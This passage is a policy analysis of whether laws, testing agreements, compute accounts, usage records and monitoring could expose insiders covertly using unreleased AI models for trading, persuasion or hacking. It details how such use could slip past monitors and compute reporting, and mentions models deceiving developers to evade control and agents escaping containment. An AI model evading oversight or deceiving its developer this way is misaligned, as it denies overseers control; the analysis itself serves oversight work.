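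Publishing a model's intended goals would force a developer who had built in a secret loyalty to lie in an official document. It would also give employees and testers a stated set of goals to compare the model against. The document itself would not reveal the loyalty, since no developer would include it.

Kwon (2025) argues in *Democracy in the Dark* that when people lack insight into who builds AI systems and how those systems might affect elections and jobs, power concentrates in a technical elite, and everyone else has to accept or reject results they do not understand. He wants the public and independent experts to have this information, with the detail adjusted to each audience.

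Stix and colleagues have the most developed proposal aimed at hidden power, which they call "targeted transparency". A board that oversees internal deployment would share information with staff who use the model and, where national security is at stake, with a government agency. The agency would receive a system card before internal use began, the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, the company's rules on who may use the model and for what, and plans for responding to a disaster. The proposal also goes beyond visibility, because the agency could "vet and veto" certain decisions in high-stakes situations.

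Stix and colleagues would give the public only an outline, because they fear more detail would encourage rivals to race. They expect companies to see some benefit in cooperating, since a government could offer energy, faster permits and protection for data centres in return.

Stix and colleagues address their recommendations to the companies, so leaders with something to hide could decline the bargain, or accept it and omit their own use of the models from the documents. An agency can learn from access rules what staff are allowed to do, but it would need usage records to learn what they actually did. Stix and colleagues recommend logs and audit trails for the oversight board, along with protected channels for whistleblowers, but their minimum package for the agency contains mostly policies, test results and plans.

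More recently, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute that works on democracy, has addressed internal use. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would not cover an executive who keeps the model for his own use.

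### Advocates worried about security and control

An article in AI Frontiers argues for government visibility because foreign spies might steal an internal model, saboteurs might corrupt it, or it might turn out to be untrustworthy even without sabotage. The article hardly mentions abuse by a company's leaders. It proposes requiring companies to be transparent about their most capable internal systems, how they use them and how they protect them. It also proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models, begin its voluntary evaluations earlier in development.

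OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) has similar aims. It says that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately decide the rules. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release, and approved outside assessors would periodically examine highly capable internal deployments and how well companies monitor them. The assessors would also track recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. But the risks it lists are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, self-improvement and loss of control. Its proposed protections against insiders are meant to secure the model weights. They would stop an employee from stealing a model but not a chief executive from using one.

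Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. In a commentary with the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) notes that Anthropic proposed a stricter arrangement eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed its tests. Khan also points out that there is no agreed way to measure self-improvement or loss of control, and that OpenAI would have CAISI develop the measures with the companies it is supposed to measure. In the calculation above, OpenAI's plan would raise *d* somewhat, though by less than it seems to until the measures exist, and would leave *a* low.

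Others want governments to have the power to investigate. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, says that several cases of AI agents escaping containment have shown voluntary reports to be insufficient, and calls for mandatory incident reporting backed by investigation. This would help with accidents, which some people in the company will want to report. But insiders who successfully exploit a model would not treat it as an incident, so it would go unreported unless a colleague recognised it as one.

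### Why one set of reports may not serve both

A security agency reading a developer's report wants to know whether the model can help build a weapon, whether a thief could copy the weights, and whether monitors would catch the model misbehaving. A developer could answer all these questions honestly and completely without revealing that its chief executive was using the model to plan a campaign against a senator. To detect that, someone worried about private power would need to know who ran the model last month, including the people at the top of the company, on whose authority, and for what purpose.

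A company's management can compile the report when the threat is a foreign spy, but when the threat is management itself, the agency needs records that the company's leaders cannot edit.

Deciding who reads the reports may cause the sharpest conflict. Fear of theft is a reason to show them to very few people, but doing so can leave power concentrated in the company or move some of it to a single agency. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that the security risks are real but observes that recent US moves have consistently restricted information and consolidated power. He wants security measures that distribute some of that power. Ball, whose 2024 article with Kokotajlo asked for publication, had become wary of strong government control by April 2026. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he proposes that private organisations verify much of what developers claim about safety,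 and he rejects a licensing agency because it would concentrate too much power over such a general technology.

Some information would be useful both to security agencies and to people worried about private power. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants developers to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Such disclosures could warn an agency that AI research was moving faster than people could supervise. They could also help outsiders estimate how far a company had pulled ahead of its rivals, the hidden advantage that Stix and colleagues tried to calculate. But the disclosures would cover only a model's work on AI research, so they would not reveal that an executive had asked it for help with an election.

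## What can governments see under present laws and programmes?

Governments learn about unreleased models through a few laws and voluntary programmes, most of them less than two years old. California and New York have laws that explicitly mention internal use, and the European Union has one that may cover it. The US federal government relies on testing agreements with developers and on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. These measures were written mostly with weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control in mind, so it would be partly luck if they also exposed an executive exploiting a model.

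### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

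The revenue test could exempt a company that never sells anything. Safe Superintelligence has no product yet and presumably little revenue, so it would probably not have to tell California about its internal use of a model, however large the model was. It would still have to report certain accidents.

A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its plan for handling catastrophic risk. The plan must cover catastrophic risk from internal use and explain how the company stops insiders and outsiders from copying or altering the weights of unreleased models. The developer must review the plan every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons. Anyone can read these plans, except for trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they describe general procedures and need not mention any particular unreleased model. The act requires a report on each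 new model only when the developer makes the model available to a third party.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives more specific information. Every three months, a large developer must send the office a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. The act doesn't specify how often developers must carry out these assessments. The office doesn't receive the full assessments, so, as Kwon and Casper point out, officials have to take the company's description at face value.

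The office must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The act lets officials pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. That provision doesn't mention the summaries, so an official who noticed something odd in one might need some other authority to share it.

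Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days of discovering them, and say whether they involved internal use. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority. The act counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or bodily injury
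- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

If an engineer copied an unreleased model's weights for private use, that would not be a reportable incident until somebody was hurt. An earlier draft may have been stricter, since a California State Assembly committee analysis says amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm.

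### What California counts as a catastrophe

Nearly everything a developer must tell California about internal use depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. The risk has to be foreseeable and material, and it can come from developing, storing, using or deploying a model. It must also pass a test of scale. A single incident would have to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Finally, the incident must involve a model doing at least one of these things:

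- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Case A, in which insiders trade on a model's forecasts, falls outside this definition because forecasting prices well is not theft and the insiders would be supervising the model. The act also excludes a loss in the value of equity, such as company shares, from damage to property. If a developer's secret trading cut a competitor's market value by $2 billion, that loss would not count. The Assembly analysis lists this exemption among those that legislators added while revising the bill.

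Case B, the covert campaign to persuade voters, is even further from being covered, because persuasion is not on the list and losing a vote in the legislature is neither an injury nor a loss of property.

Case C comes closer to meeting the definition, which mentions cyberattacks. But an executive who tells a model whose email to read, and checks what it finds, is supervising it. Reading a senator's email would also probably do far less than $1 billion in damage. The definition better covers a cyber capability that insiders hold in reserve. A developer that stores a model able to attack power grids without supervision has a catastrophic risk to assess. The quarterly summary might reveal that the capability exists, but it would not have to list who had used it.

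A secret loyalty might also count, because a model that serves the chief executive against his company's interests is arguably evading its developer's control. The chief executive's lawyers would reply that he speaks for the developer. The risk would also still need to involve mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its definition of catastrophic risk does not include political or commercial advantage. A developer could therefore leave both out of every summary it sends to California without breaking that rule. The act's whistleblower protection is similarly limited. It covers only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report a danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. An engineer who reported a covert political campaign would have to rely on California's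 general whistleblower law, which the act leaves in place.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026). Delaney and colleagues describe its text as substantially identical to California's. Large developers will have to publish a similar plan and send the state a similar quarterly summary. The act also has a section headed "Loss of equity", so it probably excludes falling share prices, as California's does.

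New York's act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Kwon and Casper find no whistleblower protections in the act, and note that it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

New York has also added a register. Before a large developer builds or runs a frontier model in the state, it must file a statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services and renew it every two years. California has no register and has to work out which companies its law covers. The New York register will help officials find the companies but won't list the models those companies use internally. It will probably also miss a company with a powerful model and almost no revenue, because it applies only to large developers.

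### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. It binds only the companies that sign it, but other developers must still show that they comply with the Act.

The Code's requirement to describe how a model is used is more useful for detecting exploitation than anything in the American measures. Delaney and colleagues report that signatories must describe a model's past and expected uses to the European AI Office, which supervises these models for the EU. These uses include developing, overseeing or evaluating other models, and the Code's definition of "use" covers use by the developer itself. An honest description would arguably have to mention a trading project or lobbying campaign that used the model. The Code also requires signatories to assess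 the risk of harmful manipulation, so it comes closer to covering case B than SB 53 does.

But this description is part of a detailed report that is due when a developer places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a model used only internally, the AI Office will mainly see the company's safety framework, a high-level account of its procedures. The Office should also hear about serious incidents at any stage of a model's life. Delaney and colleagues put the deadline for reporting these at 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

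Whether the act covers internal use is disputed. Its rules on general-purpose models refer to placing them on the market, which suggests releasing them. Kwon and Casper argue for a broader reading, drawing on a legal analysis by Matteo Pistillo, who also co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*. The argument depends on the act's distinction between a model and an AI system, which is a model plus the software that makes it usable. Supplying a system "for own use" counts as putting it into service. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the act, a model should count as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff can't do much with a bare model, so developers usually connect it to tools and company data. Most models in serious internal use would therefore be part of such a system.

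The act exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think a model that speeds up AI research would not qualify, even if its developer claimed it did, because the research is meant to produce commercial models. They think the exemption is for things like models that researchers build to study deception. They also think that a separate exemption, for research and testing before a system enters service, ends once staff start using the system for real work.

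Delaney and colleagues say more cautiously that the act "arguably" addresses internal use, though not explicitly. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that important boundaries remain untested.

If the broad reading is right, it may imply more than Kwon and Casper claim, because a model that counts as being on the market should require the detailed report too. The AI Office would then receive much more than an outline of procedures. On the narrow reading, it would get the description of use only when the developer released the model, and never for a model used only within the company. The broad reading may also depend on location. Kwon and Casper apply it to systems that companies deploy internally in the EU, so a model available only to a few executives in San Francisco might not be covered.

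### Federal testing agreements

The US government gets its main access to unreleased models through agreements between developers and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024. They renegotiated these in May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. Meta and Safe Superintelligence are not among the five companies.

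The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no permanent legal basis. Its testers check whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. They could tell the government about the capability in case C, but not about its use.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes the earlier agreements as giving the government access to "major new models" before and after their public release. That wording suggests the agreements covered models intended for release. The briefing adds that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The public may now learn even less. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on the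 models it reviews while agencies carry out Trump's latest executive order on AI.

### Executive Order 14409

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of sensitive government networks, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

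Agencies must also design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government can choose those partners together. The order says that its section on the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

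Although the scheme is otherwise voluntary, developers cannot opt out of having the NSA assess their models and may never learn the result (Breaking Defense, 2026). This matters less because the order does not require them to hand the models over. The NSA can test a released model like any other customer, but the order doesn't specify how it would test an unreleased model that a developer chose not to share.

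Even if a developer cooperated, the government would miss much of its internal use. If the order had been in force during the six weeks when only Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, the government's 30 days before release would have begun no earlier than 12 days after staff got the model. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months, and the government would have missed roughly the first five. If a developer doesn't plan to release a model, the 30 days never begin.

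Outsiders cannot check how the framework works in practice. The White House showed a draft to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft on 4 August (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) says that only participating companies would receive the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework by 10 September. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology.

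The Congressional Research Service warns that the order will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It suggests that Congress consider whether to require testing before release. Some bills already propose this requirement, but it would not cover a model that its developer never releases.

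### Why the rules miss internal use

Kwon and Casper, writing in January 2026, trace these problems to ordinary product regulation. A car maker designs and tests a car before selling it, and most of the danger comes after the sale, so regulators can impose duties that apply when the car reaches the market. But an AI developer may use an unreleased model for important work while engineers are still changing it. Kwon and Casper find three resulting gaps in the laws they examine.

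The California and New York laws are vague about which internal uses count. A developer's plan must explain how it reviews risks before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. Three executives might be able to carry out case C by using a model for a few hours a week, and their company could reasonably say that this use was not extensive.

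The laws also call for assessments at fixed points, or when the developer decides that something important has changed. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a system in January, then trains it further every day in February while connecting it to new tools. By March the system may be substantially different, but if the company considers each change too small to matter, it doesn't have to tell anyone until the next quarterly summary. The EU's Code handles this somewhat better. It requires an update when a model's capabilities change materially, for example through new tools or more computing power, though the developer still judges what is material.

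Officials may still not know enough to ask. Kwon and Casper illustrate this with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. These powers are much stronger than California's, but the department would first need to know which companies had models worth examining. The bill would forbid a company that failed to comply from deploying its model, but it defines deployment as giving outsiders access. A company could therefore break the law for years while using a model only internally, and the department might find out only if an employee talked or the company released the model.

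Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could instead depend on what a system does, for example whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure or does work that the company relies on. But only the company would know whether a system met such a test. A rule that developers must report a model once the total computing power used to run it passes a set limit would be harder to evade. That total may be a poor guide to danger, though, since case C might need very little computing power.

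### The undisclosed-models loophole

The America First Policy Institute similarly criticises federal policy for what it calls the "undisclosed-models loophole". The 30-day window in Executive Order 14409 applies to models that a developer plans to release. The order also mentions models "under development", but the institute says it is unclear whether or when this gives officials access to them. It found the same problem in the export controls that the Commerce Department placed on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. A reportedly leaked version of the department's letter named those two models, so foreign employees barred from Mythos 5 could have kept using a more capable, undisclosed successor.

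The institute proposes three remedies. The mildest is to extend the voluntary framework, so that developers offer access to an undisclosed model as soon as it matches or beats the best model the company otherwise has. The agencies running the framework could do this by broadly interpreting the phrase about models under development. They may already have done so, but the framework is secret, so outsiders can't tell. A company that wanted to hide something could still decline to take part.

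Under the second remedy, the president would require top companies to give the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies this access. This would cover developers that don't want to cooperate, but the institute doesn't say which law would give the president the power. Under the third, companies would report regularly, perhaps every month, on their best undisclosed models. The reports could be voluntary or compulsory, and would include test scores, security weaknesses and how much computing power the company uses to run the models.

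All three would use the order's classified cyber benchmark to decide which models are covered. This suits the institute's purposes, because it is mainly worried about hacking and theft, and a fixed threshold makes it harder for a company to avoid disclosure by calling a model unfinished. But if insiders had a version tuned to forecast markets or persuade voters, it might be no better at hacking than the company's other models. It could then stay below the threshold even if it were the best in the world at those tasks. The institute would add benchmarks for other dangers, such as biological weapons, as they become serious, but it doesn't mention persuasion or finance.

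### Would any of this expose cases A, B and C?

The table shows what officials would probably learn while the insiders were still using the unreleased model, assuming that developers obey the law and answer honestly.

| Source of information | Case A: covert trading | Case B: covert persuasion | Case C: hoarded cyber capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California) | Nothing | Nothing | Perhaps that the capability exists |
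| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Nothing | Nothing | Perhaps that the capability exists |
| EU Code, if internal use is covered | Perhaps, in the description of use | Perhaps, in the description of use or the manipulation assessment | The capability, and perhaps its use |
| EU Code, if it is not | Nothing until release | Nothing until release | Little until release, except serious incidents |
| CAISI agreements | Nothing | Nothing | The capability, if the developer submits the model |
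| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing | Nothing | The capability, if the developer takes part and plans a release |
| Access to undisclosed models (proposed) | Nothing | Nothing | The capability, soon after the model becomes the company's best |
| Monthly reports (proposed) | At most, a total for computing power | At most, a total for computing power | Test scores and a total for computing power |

Officials do best in case C, because a government that learns of the capability early can start repairing its own systems. They can do much less if they learn that a model is a good forecaster or debater, since they can't protect every trader and voter from it.

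Only the EU's Code calls for the kind of information that could expose cases A and B, and only if the broad reading of the act is correct. A state legislature could copy the requirement without waiting for that dispute to end, by having developers describe their main internal uses in the summaries they already send. This would not expose executives who hide a project from the staff who write the summaries, but a company that exploited a model as a matter of policy would have to disclose that use or lie about it.

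To keep SB 53 up to date, California's Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

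## Could reports on computing and model use expose covert exploitation?

An overseer who wants to know what insiders are doing with an unreleased model could ask the developer for two kinds of records. A compute account shows how much of the developer's computing capacity goes to training, experiments, customers and internal use. A usage record lists who ran which model, when, with what permissions and for what purpose. Compute accounts are easier to compile and less intrusive, but usage records are much more likely to expose an executive's private project.

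### What the records would contain

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, explain how a developer could compile a compute account. They want to track how far AI is taking over AI research, and the account is one of fourteen measures they propose. It would divide computing among the stages of training, evaluation, experiments, customers and internal inference. Inference means running a trained model, so internal inference is the computing that staff use when they chat with a model or set agents to work. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision.)

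Developers already have most of this information. They track computing closely because it is expensive, and they reserve hardware for large training runs months in advance. Sorting computing use into categories is harder. Chan and colleagues suggest using one program to label each computing job staff submit and another to sort the logs of internal chats and agents.

They also propose a simpler financial measure, the capital share of research spending:

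capital share = (computing costs for research ÷ total research spending) × 100

A developer that spends $8 billion of a $10 billion research budget on computing has a capital share of 80%. A rising share might mean that AI is replacing researchers, although larger training runs or more expensive chips would also raise it. The share could help an overseer judge how many researchers a chief executive would still have to persuade or deceive, but it can't reveal misuse.

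A usage record might give only the person's account, the model version, the time and the amount of computing used. A fuller record would add the requests, the replies and the files the model opened. In either kind, any entry for purpose is the least reliable, because someone has to declare or infer it.

Permissions are easier to check. Chan and colleagues propose that developers list what their AI systems may do, such as changing the company's code, starting a training run or opening sensitive data, and which of these actions need human approval. They warn that practice may differ from the list, since managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without much thought. An official could compare the list with usage records to look for actions it does not allow.

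Exploitation through AI might leave more evidence than exploitation through people. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems produce extensive logs and intermediate reasoning, so their work can be easier to audit than the same work done by a human. An executive who plans a campaign with a model may leave fewer human witnesses but a complete transcript of the planning, if the company keeps one.

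### A worked example with one million chips

Suppose that a developer has one million chips and reports each month how it used them. The numbers are invented.

| Use | Chips in March | Chips in April |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 400,000 | 300,000 |
| Experiments | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Customers | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Internal use | 80,000 | 180,000 |
| Unexplained | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The account is accurate to 2%, which leaves 20,000 chips unexplained. If each chip runs ten agents, the number of agents that fit within the error is

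1,000,000 × 0.02 × 10 = 200,000

For comparison, Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. At ten to a chip, they would occupy 3,000 chips, or 0.3% of the developer's capacity. Agents that run on a very large model might need more hardware, but even if each needed a whole chip, 20,000 agents would fit within the margin of error.

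More precise accounts would not help much. An error of 0.1% would still leave room for 10,000 agents, and the account would have to be accurate to 0.001% for ten missing chips to stand out.

Insiders could hide their activity even if the developer accounted for every chip, because it could correctly report the chief executive's private project as "internal use".

Monthly averages can also conceal short bursts of computing. An average of 20,000 unexplained chips over a 30-day month could mean that 300,000 chips were used for two days. Staff and customers would probably notice suddenly losing access to that many chips, but an official who saw only the monthly average would not.

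Totals are better at showing large diversions and sudden shifts. In April, the developer moves 100,000 chips from training to internal use while the number serving customers stays the same. Chan and colleagues recommend comparing internal and external inference because ordinary growth would probably increase both. An official who saw April's figures could ask which teams had received the extra chips. There might be a good explanation, such as a new coding agent popular with staff, or the company might have begun a secret effort to automate its research.

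The developer's categories also need clear definitions. Anthropic has published a small part of a compute account, covering one week in July 2026. According to Mint, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing for AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing for research driven by AI. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the same figures as computing for "safety monitoring". Safety research and watching agents for bad behaviour are different activities, and a regulator would need to know which the developer had counted. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic calls the figures conservative estimates and notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing.

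### Trading, persuasion and hacking

All three cases of exploitation could be very small. The table gives each an invented size, again assuming ten agents or conversations per chip and one million chips in total.

| Case | Size | Chips | Share of capacity | Most suspicious entry in a usage record | Possible innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: covert trading | 500 agents | 50 | 0.005% | Three people give the model filings and current prices every day | A test of how well it forecasts |
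| B: covert persuasion | 5,000 conversations at once | 500 | 0.05% | A helpful-only version has permission to post on social media | An approved study of online influence |
| C: private cyberattack | 100 agents | 10 | 0.001% | The model connects to another organisation's network | A security test that the organisation requested |

A compute account would miss all three, which together use only 560 chips. A usage record could expose each of them, but an official would have to investigate further.

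In case A, the requests might look exactly like those of a research project on forecasting. An investigator could compare the dates of the requests with brokers' and exchanges' records of trades by people close to the company. Either set of records would prove little on its own.

Permissions are especially useful in case B. A safety tester who wants to know whether the model can write propaganda has no obvious reason to let it post its output where real voters will read it. But if the head of public affairs only asks for lobbying advice, he needs no unusual permissions, and his usage record would look like that of someone doing his job.

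In case C, the official would want to know whose software the model was examining, since repairs and attacks begin with the same search for flaws. A company would normally examine its own code, but not a senator's mail server. If the insiders keep the flaws for later, though, the official would have no connection to an outside network to find. Even the name of the software might not help, because the company and the senator's office may both run the same widely used program.

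### Means, motive and opportunity

The most detailed proposal for reports on insiders comes from Delaney and colleagues, who group the evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

Means are what an insider could do with the internal model but not with a public one. Developers would report experiments on whether the model helps experts with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and compare its test scores with those of public models. They would also report whether it refuses clearly harmful requests from staff.

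The evidence on motive includes background checks for sensitive jobs, breaches of security rules, and the number of employees and contractors the company has flagged as possible risks.

For opportunity, developers would explain who can access the model and what would prevent or detect misuse. They would give approximate numbers of employees and contractors at each level of access, from those who can only send the model requests to those who can retrain it and the few who can access its weights. They would separately count those who can use versions with weaker safety filters, such as helpful-only versions. Developers would also state whether they log every interaction, use software to look for unusual patterns in the logs, and require more than one person to approve sensitive operations.

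Developers would send these reports to the regulator at least every three months. A developer would also have to send a new report within 14 days if a change seriously undermined its argument that its internal use was safe.

The access counts seem to be the most useful part of the reports for exposing exploitation by leaders. Suppose that 2,000 people can use a developer's newest model, 60 can use the helpful-only version, and three have a special arrangement. An official could ask who the three are and why they need it. However, Delaney and colleagues ask only for approximate counts, and rounding could easily hide three people. A regulator worried about exploitation by the chief executive would want exact numbers and job titles.

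The evidence on motive would help much less, because a company's vetting might catch an indebted engineer or a foreign agent but is unlikely to flag the chief executive. The evidence on means has a different gap. The tests in the insider section cover weapons and hacking, and Delaney and colleagues want to prevent sabotage of AI research, catastrophic misuse and theft of the weights. They list persuasion only among the abilities of models that misbehave on their own, and they don't mention trading. Giving an already assessed model one new tool also would not by itself require a new report, so insiders could connect the model to a brokerage account and the regulator might not hear about it until the next quarter, if at all.

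Delaney and colleagues ask for a brief description of what staff have used the models for, particularly in important decisions such as how to allocate computing. The description belongs to the part of the report about AI misbehaviour, which they consider more suitable for a public summary. An honest description might mention a trading project, and the access counts could then show how few people were able to run it.

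Keeping the details about insiders in a confidential annex makes sense against a lone employee but does nothing against a chief executive, who already knows the company's security arrangements or can ask for them. The secrecy may even help the executive, because staff can't read the annex and notice what it leaves out.

Companies are still poorly protected against more capable insiders. Delaney and colleagues cite Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company said that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more security than it had achieved. They are mainly concerned with people working with foreign intelligence services, but executives who can change the security rules might be just as hard to stop.

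### Federal reporting rules that came and went

Researchers discussed compute reports well before governments asked for them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) encouraged pilot schemes but did not recommend that all developers report comprehensively. It noted that nobody had settled who should have access to the reports.

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of the most powerful models. Developers had to describe their training plans, their protections for model weights, and the results of their safety tests. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The order also directed the department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models.

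The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required developers to report quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. His own Executive Order 14409 set up voluntary testing but did not restore the compute reports.

The old rules would probably not have exposed cases A, B and C anyway, because they covered how developers trained models and where the chips were, and all three cases take place after training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly notes that knowing where chips are and who owns them gives a regulator only limited information about what people do with them.

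*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) offers a better format, modelled on the financial reports that companies send to regulators. For each activity, a developer would give a final figure, show the calculation, and justify any estimates or exemptions. The activities it lists, from data curation to testing, all belong to model development, but a government could add lines for internal use, perhaps one for released models and another for undisclosed ones.

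The America First Policy Institute suggests monthly reports, which would supply the second of these lines. A narrower total is easier to check. If undisclosed models use 30,000 of the chips in the worked example, the same 2% error would leave 600 chips unexplained instead of 20,000. But 600 chips are still enough for cases A, B and C at once.

### Cloud companies as witnesses

Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, which keep their own records and don't report to the developer's chief executive. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use these companies as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. Cloud companies already have billing data and basic technical information about how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to measure how much computing a job uses and to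 distinguish large-scale training from inference.

The cloud company would not have to read the customer's code or data to do this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes this as a particular advantage of measuring computing, because an outsider checking a model's abilities may need access to sensitive details. A regulator could compare the developer's totals with its suppliers' totals. If a developer reported 900,000 chips and its suppliers had billed it for a million, the developer would have to explain the difference.

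Cloud companies are much worse placed than banks to judge what an insider is doing. A bank can at least see who receives a suspicious payment, but to a cloud company, a forecast for a secret trading fund and help with a spreadsheet both look like inference. Heim and colleagues say that without access to a customer's code and data, a provider cannot currently confirm even whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

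Cloud companies could watch for unusually heavy use. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers making them track when the computing used to run a model exceeds the computing used to train it by a set amount. The paper notes that this would be more intrusive than watching for training runs, because the provider would have to learn something about what the computing was for. It might also miss dangerous uses, since they may not need extraordinary amounts of computing.

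Case C shows how badly the limit could fail. Suppose the model took 10²⁶ operations to train and each of the ten chips performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together the chips perform 10¹⁶ a second, so they would need 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 317 years, to equal the training run. If the limit applied to everyone's combined use of the model, ordinary work might eventually cross it, but this would not draw attention to the insiders.

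Some cloud companies are also not very independent of the developers they would report on. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that the most advanced AI research took place at the largest cloud companies or in partnership with them. OpenAI worked with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. Other developers run their own data centres. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to these data centres, so that a developer cannot avoid oversight by using its own chips, but the reports would then come from another department of the same company.

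### Reading a billion decisions

Full usage records would be far too long for officials to read. Anthropic's systems analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents in August 2026, according to Mint. At ten seconds each, reviewing a billion decisions would take more than 17,000 people a month of full-time work.

Anthropic relies on software instead. One monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of these reach a human. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies that it reviews 50 to 100 million a week.

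Like OpenAI's internal monitoring, these systems may flag nothing when a model obediently helps an executive. A government would therefore need its own search criteria, and probably its own software, because a developer's model might not reliably assess the conduct of the developer's leaders.

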